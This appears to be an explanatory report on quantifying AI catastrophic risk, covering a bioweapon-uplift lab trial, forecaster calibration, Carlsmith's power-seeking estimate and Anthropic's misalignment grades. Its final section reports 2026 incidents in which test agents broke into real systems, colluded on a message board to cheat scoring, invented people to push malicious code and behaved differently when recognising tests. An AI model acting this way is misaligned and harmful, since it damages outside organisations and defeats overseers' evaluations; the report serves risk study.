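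The difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction or a large improvement. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

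AI seemed to help more with partial progress. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and those with AI finished about six days sooner. The team tracked 22 stages across four of the tasks, and 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the AI group. Because so few people completed the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

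The result is some evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached Righetti's 10-point threshold. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the difference in core-sequence success runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. But the comparison is rough, because his hypothetical trial lasts longer and requires one continuous procedure, while the real participants did separate, partly simplified tasks.

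### The trial's result in the calculation

The next table multiplies laboratory success by the low, middle and high estimates from the pooled model and keeps every other factor unchanged. The trial tested novices, so the middle column applies the multiplier only to graduates and other people. The last column shows the result if PhDs gained as much.

| Multiplier for laboratory success | Annual chance of an epidemic, novices gain | Annual chance, everyone gains |
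|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 0.74 | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 1.42 | 0.17% | 0.22% |
| 2.62 | 0.21% | 0.40% |

If only novices gain, the highest multiplier raises the total by less than 40%, because novices contribute about a quarter of the baseline. The multipliers describe a typical single task, but the laboratory step covers a whole sequence of tasks. For the core sequence, Hong and colleagues' model gave a multiplier of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Those values produce almost the same range, 0.14% to 0.20%.

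Other factors are much more uncertain. Righetti thinks the rate of attempts among PhDs could be ten times lower or ten times higher than his central value. Without AI, varying that rate alone across its range changes the overall risk from 0.05% to 1.2%. A much larger trial could therefore narrow the estimate for the laboratory step and still leave the overall risk almost as uncertain.

### Newer models and more skilled attackers

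Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The models were often wrong about molecular cloning, the stage where most participants got stuck, and a newer model that made fewer mistakes might help there. There seems to be no comparable public trial of 2026 models. People may also get better at using AI. The participants had four hours of training in it, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. But those who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, so practice alone may not be enough.

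The trial excluded anyone with much laboratory experience. Experts may gain more than novices from the same model, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, or less, because they already know much of what it could tell them. With a multiplier of 2.62, the risk in the table above is almost twice as high if PhDs benefit too. The trial also doesn't measure the abilities covered by CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons, because it tested novices on known procedures.

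The trial also did not test what people could achieve by persisting for several months. Its 39 four-hour sessions amount to about four weeks of full-time work. Righetti estimates that only about 16% of would-be attackers who put in a month would continue for six months. But in the survey he used, about 85% of the graduates' expected successes came from people who continued that long. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the people most likely to succeed. In other ways it was easier than a real attempt, since the participants had a working laboratory, were paid and had no need to hide.

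*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, meaning skill learned by practice rather than from written instructions. Its case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One success shows that a determined person can do this, but not how many others would fail. The trial gives the argument some support, because more than half the novices managed cell culture without AI, although the team had expected tacit knowledge to make it difficult. The low completion rate for the full sequence is evidence against the argument.

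### How forecasters responded to the trial

Before the results were out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the median predictions with the outcome:

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
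| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Participants in the earlier survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, while these forecasters overestimated how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory. Both mistakes are consistent with test scores being a poor guide to practical help. If they are, the earlier survey's conditional forecast of 1.5% was probably too high.

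The new group's starting estimate is also hard to reconcile with that 1.5%. Their median forecast was only a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. AI had already passed the virology test when they made this forecast. The two groups were made up of mostly or entirely different people, which may explain some of the gap.

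After learning the results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues had also asked what the risk would be if a 2026 trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median rose to 0.7%, slightly more than double the original 0.3%. In Righetti's calculation, a fivefold gain for novices alone would also roughly double the risk, from 0.15% to 0.30%. The two methods give fairly similar relative effects, but they aren't fully independent, because Righetti drew on the institute's first survey.

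The medians do not show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of forecasters gave a probability of 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. On the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, the same outbreak is at risk level 4 if its probability is 0.005% and at risk level 7 if it is 1%.

### Calibration on rare events

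A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 0.3% chance happen about three times in a thousand. Nobody can check this for epidemics. If the true risk were constant at 0.3% a year, the chance of 30 years without such an epidemic would be 91%, and at 1.5% it would still be 64%. It would take about 250 years without one to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. The count of past events is also uncertain. Righetti, for example, lists the 1977 influenza pandemic as a possible accidental release. He also cites JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, for the point that comparing predictions of rare events with the past does little to validate them.

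Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the estimates. Righetti took the first survey's answers to imply between 1 and 100 attempts a year per million biology PhDs. He calculated that 100 per million would mean about two attacks a year by capable PhDs and an epidemic every two or three years, which hasn't happened. One per million would mean a 0.4% chance of an epidemic each year, which is too low for the historical record to rule out.

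Forecasters reply that they can at least show skill on related questions that have answers. Superforecasters predicted the trial's results better than virologists, though Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and this was a single study. This skill also had only a limited connection to views on the larger risk. The 15 people who best predicted the trial's results had an initial median estimate of 0.18% for the risk of an outbreak, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, and they disagreed widely among themselves.

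They can also point out that governments and companies have to make decisions before better evidence exists, and that an explicit 0.3% is easier to challenge than what one terrorism scholar, quoted by Righetti, called "rather vague and imprecise predictions". These are good reasons to ask for numbers, but they don't make the numbers accurate. The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's answers, which may mean that they learned something or only that they moved towards the middle of the group.

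Shorter-term forecasts offer a better test. After seeing the first trial's results, the forecasters' median prediction for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated with 2026 models and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. A result of 25% would show that they had again misjudged how quickly AI was improving, and their earlier answers imply that they should then more than double their estimate of the outbreak risk.

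## Estimates of risk from misaligned AI

Researchers call an AI model misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Forecasters have no record of catastrophes caused by such models comparable to the natural outbreaks and past plots used to forecast epidemics. The baseline is zero, because this kind of harm can't happen without AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate the risk at about 5% by 2070, and later raised the figure to more than 10%. His reviewers could see exactly where they disagreed with him, but their totals ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. Anthropic has much more evidence about real models than Carlsmith had, but it grades the risk from its current models in words and has not tied those grades to numbers. In August 2026 it changed the grade from "very low" to "low".

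### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with a flawed goal may seek power that nobody meant to give it.

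Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
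| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 3 depends on a problem with training, where developers reward the behaviour they can observe but can't tell from it what goal a system has learned. Premise 5 is far from certain, partly because people would probably notice and respond to early failures.

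The last column is also a rough version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. It gives a 14% chance of at least a trillion dollars of damage and a 5% chance of the worst outcome.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. He did not revise the six probabilities behind the original figure, so readers can't tell which ones he would now raise. Small increases in several of them would be enough to roughly double the estimate. For example, raising each of the first five by a seventh (so that 65% becomes 74%) brings the product to about 10%. Treating the first two premises as certain has nearly the same effect, because the other four probabilities multiply to 9.9%.

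### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost any event look improbable by splitting it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. His example was a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage, and so about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

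Yudkowsky blamed three habits. People don't fully adjust the probabilities of later stages for the success of earlier ones. They are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%. And they forget that the outcome could happen without every stage. The second habit alone can make the final estimate much too low. If six stages each have a true probability of 95%, their product is 74%, but an analyst who cautiously gives each one 80% gets 26%.

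Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this objection when he reviewed Carlsmith's work. For his own estimate he used a version with three premises from Carlsmith's appendix:

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
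| Unsafe systems, once deployed, cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| **Product** | **4.6%** | **77%** |

Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, because he might have committed the fallacy himself and because other routes to catastrophe exist. But he and Carlsmith used the same three stages, so the gap between their estimates comes mostly from disagreement about AI rather than from the fallacy. If Carlsmith had adopted only Soares's number for the last premise, his total would have been 22%. On a logarithmic scale, that premise accounts for just over half of the gap. The first premise, about when powerful AI will arrive, accounts for about a tenth, so resolving that disagreement would do little to bring their estimates closer.

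In the shorter version, Carlsmith reached about the same total with three premises as with six, which also partly answers the objection. The check is weak, though, because he chose both sets of numbers, and someone who already has a total in mind can easily pick numbers that reproduce it.

### Stories that seem too likely

Adding detail to a scenario can also raise estimates of its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked professional forecasters about a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group gave the suspension alone an average probability of 0.14%, while another gave a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension 0.47%. The second event can't be more probable than the first, but the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension and made it easier to imagine.

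Carlsmith's premises form a story, and a reader who has accepted that companies will build and deploy dangerous systems, and that these systems will cause a trillion dollars of damage, may think the final disaster more likely than the evidence warrants. Multiplying the conditional probabilities does not remove this bias, because the probabilities already contain it.

David Thorstad, a philosopher who also reviewed the work, makes a related criticism in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*. He argues that Carlsmith gives too little support to the claim that advanced systems would tend to seek power, although most of the argument depends on it. If Thorstad is right, a moderate figure such as 40% for premise 3 isn't cautious, because it gives a large probability to a claim that nobody has yet shown to be likely.

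Nobody can tell from the product alone which bias is larger. Carlsmith offered his numbers as rough subjective estimates, and they are mainly useful for getting people to identify the premise they reject. One possible safeguard is to have someone other than the scenario's writer estimate its probability. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and the losses. Underwriters have a reason to resist a good story, because they lose business if they price a risk too high and lose money if they price it too low. But a vivid scenario could still influence them, and they have no claims data for this kind of event.

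### How Anthropic argues for its grade

Carlsmith's estimate covers all AI systems that might be built by 2070. Anthropic assesses only the models it has now, so a "low" grade today is compatible with a 10% risk over several decades.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Since February 2026 the policy has included regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The 186-page August 2026 report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

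The section on misalignment is the most formal part of Anthropic's risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critical commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through it claim by claim. Anthropic lists eight pathways to harm, in four pairs. A model could undermine AI safety research, either broadly or on a chosen target. It could tamper with code or training data to make later models more dangerous. It could operate outside its developer's control, inside or outside the company. Or it could interfere with another AI developer or a major government. The list excludes harm that a model causes by mistake.

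Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents. It divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown and pervasive (present in a wide range of situations), and unknown and context-dependent (present only in some). For each kind:

Risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The structure resembles Carlsmith's, but Anthropic fills it with words:

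| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would someone prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Included in Claim 4 | Low, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

The argument also depends on three other claims. Claim 1 is that current models are unlikely to be very good at misbehaving without anyone noticing. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the risk well enough. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

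Two readers can accept the second row in full, without misreading it, and still reach totals that differ by a factor of more than 60. Suppose the first takes "very unlikely" to mean 1%, assumes a 10% chance that such a model would attempt something catastrophic, and reads "somewhat likely" as a 60% chance that someone would prevent it. Her total is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04%. If the second reader uses 10%, 50% and 50%, the total is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

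### When one claim supports the others

Many of the claims rest on Claim 1, and Anthropic acknowledges that several would fail if it were false. The company argues that it would probably have seen signs of severe misalignment by now, but this argument works only if the models can't hide misalignment well.

This is the shared-cause problem from reactor safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claim 1 has a 95% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and a 1% chance that the safeguards miss it. If it is false, both chances are 50%. Averaged over the two cases, each chance is about 3.5%, and multiplying these averages gives 0.12%. Multiplying the chances within each case and then averaging gives the correct figure, 1.3%. Nearly all of this risk comes from the 5% chance that Claim 1 is false, so better evidence for Claim 1 would reduce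 the estimate far more than another safeguard that depends on it.

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but doubts that the evidence is as strong as Anthropic suggests. Most of that evidence comes from tests, and a model that could hide its behaviour might also behave differently when it recognised a test. He also rejects Claim 6. If misalignment is pervasive and still unknown, Anthropic has already failed to detect it, so there is little reason to expect the company to stop the harm.

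His objection to Claim 7 applies to any list of pathways. Anthropic chose the eight dangers it prepared for, so its success against them is poor evidence about a danger it did not think of. A fairer test would use pathways that the safeguards' designers had never seen. Anthropic could reply that its eight pathways are broad, and that protections such as limits on a model's access work against many attacks at once. Some protections do work this way, but they don't help much with harm that a model causes incidentally during an ordinary task, which the pathways mostly leave out.

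### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic first published a grade for this risk in October 2025, as practice for later reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In the full text, Anthropic (2025) was only "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals. The company used the words "very low" again in 2026, in a February report on Opus 4.6, an April update on Mythos Preview, and the system cards for two later models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

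| Date | Models | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
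| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Low |

In Anthropic's judgement, therefore, the risk had risen before the main word in its risk estimate changed. For instance, Anthropic had seen in Mythos Preview a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. The added phrases show that the risk rose, but not by how much.

The word changed in the August Risk Report, between the releases of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the difference between the two models' grades is not evidence that Opus 5.5 behaves worse. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, discussed in the next section. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, identifies the immediate cause as an evaluation of Mythos 5 by the UK AI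 Security Institute. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of that incident when it published the report.

Anthropic thought that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. That can be a sound reason to raise an estimate. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if a company's argument is correct and 1% if it isn't. If the company raises its probability that the argument is wrong from 1% to 10%, its overall estimate rises from about 0.02% to 0.11%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) argued in *Probing the Improbable* that when an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is flawed often matters more than the probability it yields.

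Mowshowitz gives a simpler reason why the overall risk could not be "very low". Anthropic graded one part of it, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would call the overall risk at least "low" and is inclined to say "medium", but he notes that nobody has strictly defined the difference.

A grade can also turn out to have been wrong from the start. In August, Anthropic retroactively raised its February grade for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that some of its filters had been off for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the document.

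### Outside reviews

METR reviewed the 2025 pilot and, according to Bowman and colleagues, agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. In May 2026, METR published a review of a different part of the February report, on automated research, where Anthropic had again concluded that the risk was "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the models had already saturated most of the relevant tests.

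Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have reviewed the August misalignment grade with similar access. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, has been able to request an external review since April 2026 but had not done so for this report. Mowshowitz urged it to request one next time. His commentary is detailed, but he could work only from what Anthropic had published, and some of the claims depend on how well the company's internal safeguards perform.

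### How differently people read the same words

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, discovered in 1951 that people read very different odds into the same verbal grade. His analysts had written that an attack on Yugoslavia should be considered a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He described the episode in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) and proposed fixed ranges for such terms, such as 75% give or take 12 points for "probable".

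The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later adopted a scale of this kind, in which "unlikely" means a probability below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The answers differed significantly from the official ranges even when the volunteers had the definitions available. In a later study in 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that people generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. People's interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions better when the numerical range appeared beside the term in the sentence.

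People make larger errors with very small probabilities. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told heart patients about a possible side effect of their medicine that occurs in about 0.04% of users. Patients who read that it was "rare" estimated their chance of getting it at 18% on average, while those who saw the number estimated about 2%. The second group still overestimated the risk, but their average error was about a ninth as large.

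Anthropic's terms are harder to interpret than the IPCC's because they have no published ranges and describe expected harm instead of probability. One reader might call a 1 in 100,000 chance of 500 million deaths very low because the event is improbable, while another would call the same risk enormous because the expected loss is 5,000 lives. Anthropic could not simply adopt the IPCC's scale, because the lowest term on that scale covers everything below 1% and would apply equally to a risk of 1 in 200 and a risk of 1 in 10 million.

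Anthropic could avoid the false precision that Wisakanto and colleagues object to by giving a range as wide as its uncertainty. If "low" meant that the company thought the chance of a catastrophe in the next year was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200, readers would learn how uncertain it was and could ask whether a company should run a 1 in 200 risk. They could also tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" reflected a doubling of the estimate or a hundredfold increase.

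## What the 2026 agent incidents show about estimated probabilities

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability, although nobody had told them to attack those systems. Before then, risk assessors mostly had to imagine how a model might act outside its developer's control. They now have observed frequencies for some steps in that pathway. In one set of British tests, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 8% of runs. That figure comes from hard hacking tasks with safeguards switched off, so it doesn't measure the chance of harm in ordinary use. The known harm was small, but a handful of incidents is weak evidence that the next one will also be mild.

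### The incidents

The largest incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of this effort seems to have gone into finding out how the test was scored, so that the agents could cheat.

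According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An alarm about its own network prompted OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Four of the runs hit the same organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the fifth, a malicious software package ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, a model scanned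 about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a third case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious one, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

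### From counts to step probabilities

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unauthorised action in 10 of those runs (8.2%). Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval from 4.5% to 14.4%.

The average hides large differences between models. AISI attributes two of the 19 actions to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Mythos 5, so the other nine of the ten runs were of Mythos 5.

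| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the headline rate would probably have been closer to 21%. An assessor who wants a step probability for a particular model should use that model's row, even though its interval is wider.

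Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume the runs were independent. They were not, since one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 40 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 3% to 21%.

The rate in Anthropic's review was six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, which is roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's. Much of the gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. AISI had deliberately given every agent internet access, and it counted attempts as well as successes. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, and its total includes every run in which a model could have obtained access, whether or not it found an open connection. Someone could make the risk look low by quoting Anthropic's figure or high by quoting AISI's, even though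 both are arithmetically correct.

Neither count covers the whole pathway:

P(serious harm in a run) = P(agent acts outside its limits) × P(it gets into a real system, given that) × P(serious harm, given both)

AISI's data provide an estimate of the first factor. Anthropic's six runs can't provide one for the second, because Anthropic selected runs that had succeeded and didn't report how many attempts failed. The third factor has to be estimated from judgement or a larger set of incidents.

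### What the rates depend on

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

Before the July breach, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. A company could considerably raise or lower its measured rate of misbehaviour just by changing the share of impossible tasks in its test.

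The probability also depends on safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. If a hundredfold reduction also applied to AISI's 8.2%, and one ordinary task in 10,000 put an agent under similar pressure, the chance of unauthorised action would be about 1 in 12 million per task. A service that handled 100 million agent tasks a day would still have about eight cases a day, most of which would probably fail or do little damage. The one-in-10,000 share and the daily volume are invented, and nobody has shown that the hundredfold reduction carries over to other tests.

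AISI later tested OpenAI's models in a simulation, again without the filters. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted targets in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. According to Help Net Security, Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did, and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval. When AISI made the limits explicit in the instructions, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

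OpenAI's own tests, described earlier, ranked the two newer models in the opposite order, with Sol often trying to cheat and Astra never doing so. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post, criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement. OpenAI's results and the independent findings can both be correct, since a model may respect one kind of boundary and ignore another. An assessor therefore can't use the misbehaviour rate from one test in every pathway.

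### The rule of three

Developers would like to show that such behaviour is extremely rare, and one form of evidence is a long series of tests without an incident. By the rule of three, if *n* independent runs produce no incident, the 95% upper bound on the probability *p* of an incident in each run is about 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no incident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when *p* is small. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3.

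For the five models with no incidents in 44 runs, the rule gives an upper bound of about 7% (the table has 8% because it uses a two-sided interval). AISI's data are therefore compatible with those five models misbehaving, on average, at more than twice Sol's observed rate.

Estimating very small probabilities requires an enormous number of tests. The next table uses the cost of a long, realistic test, a run on AISI's simulated company network Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

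| Upper bound to establish | Runs needed without an incident | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $500 million |

The three million runs would take about 5,300 years if done one after another. Shorter tests would take much less time, but they would give agents less opportunity to get stuck and try another way. If one incident occurred in *n* runs, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer would need 4.7 million runs to support the same claim. Even if all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review had been free of incidents, they would have supported an upper bound of only about 1 in 47,000.

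### Shared models and recognised tests

Three million runs of one model are not independent trials, because every copy has the same weights. If training has left a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions, every copy shares it, and testers won't find it until they test those conditions. Repeating one task many times measures how much the model's behaviour varies on that task. Testers have to vary the tasks to learn how it behaves on others, and they have to test each new model separately.

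In July the agents also influenced one another directly. Most of the 700 attackers joined an attack that others had already started. OpenAI describes one agent that had doubts about attacking Hugging Face, paused, and went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. For estimating how often a large attack starts, the 700 agents therefore count as roughly one event. An assessor who counted them separately among tens of thousands of agents might calculate a rate of a few per cent and wrongly treat it as precise.

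If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the tests will underestimate how often it misbehaves, and running more of them can't remove this bias. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 3,000 tests it would misbehave 0.3 times on average, so there is a 74% chance that the testers would see no misbehaviour. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

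Recognition can also bias an estimate upwards, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would refuse to do to real people. AISI considers this awareness the main limitation of its simulated attacks. In Anthropic's incidents, models mistook real systems for simulated ones. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in an exercise, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. But a mistaken belief doesn't explain every case. The older Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and continued anyway. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions against inferring a trend from three incidents.

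### What developers had said beforehand

Before July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a probability that an agent under test would break into another organisation. OpenAI had not published its estimates for loss of control, and Anthropic had rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low" without giving a number.

It is hard to say whether the incidents contradict Anthropic's grade. The company considers its three cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models believed they were following instructions. The pathways in its August risk report exclude harm that a model causes by mistake, so on this view the grade doesn't cover much of what happened. The organisations that Claude broke into suffered the same intrusion however the failure is classified. A company can, even unintentionally, keep a risk estimate low by defining the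 risk in a way that excludes awkward events.

The testers' assumptions about their own tests are easier to judge. Anthropic acknowledges that a hacking exercise may seem low-risk because its targets are fictional, and that it needs to change how it models such threats. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Both had estimated the danger of a test mainly from its contents, but the danger depended more on what the agent could reach.

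### Near misses before the breach

Before the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI had several near misses of the kind nuclear regulators look for. On 8 May an agent tried and failed to get internet access through a service meant for installing software. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, staff removed the access they found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The breach began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

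Assessors usually have to guess the chance that people will notice a problem and stop it, but these events provide data. Staff had three opportunities to stop the agents, in late May, late June and early July, and none of their responses prevented the breach. Three failures are too few for a confident estimate, because even if each opportunity had an independent 60% chance of success, all three would fail about 6% of the time. But the three failures are a good reason to doubt a risk model that assumes a 99% chance that people will notice a problem and stop it.

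OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

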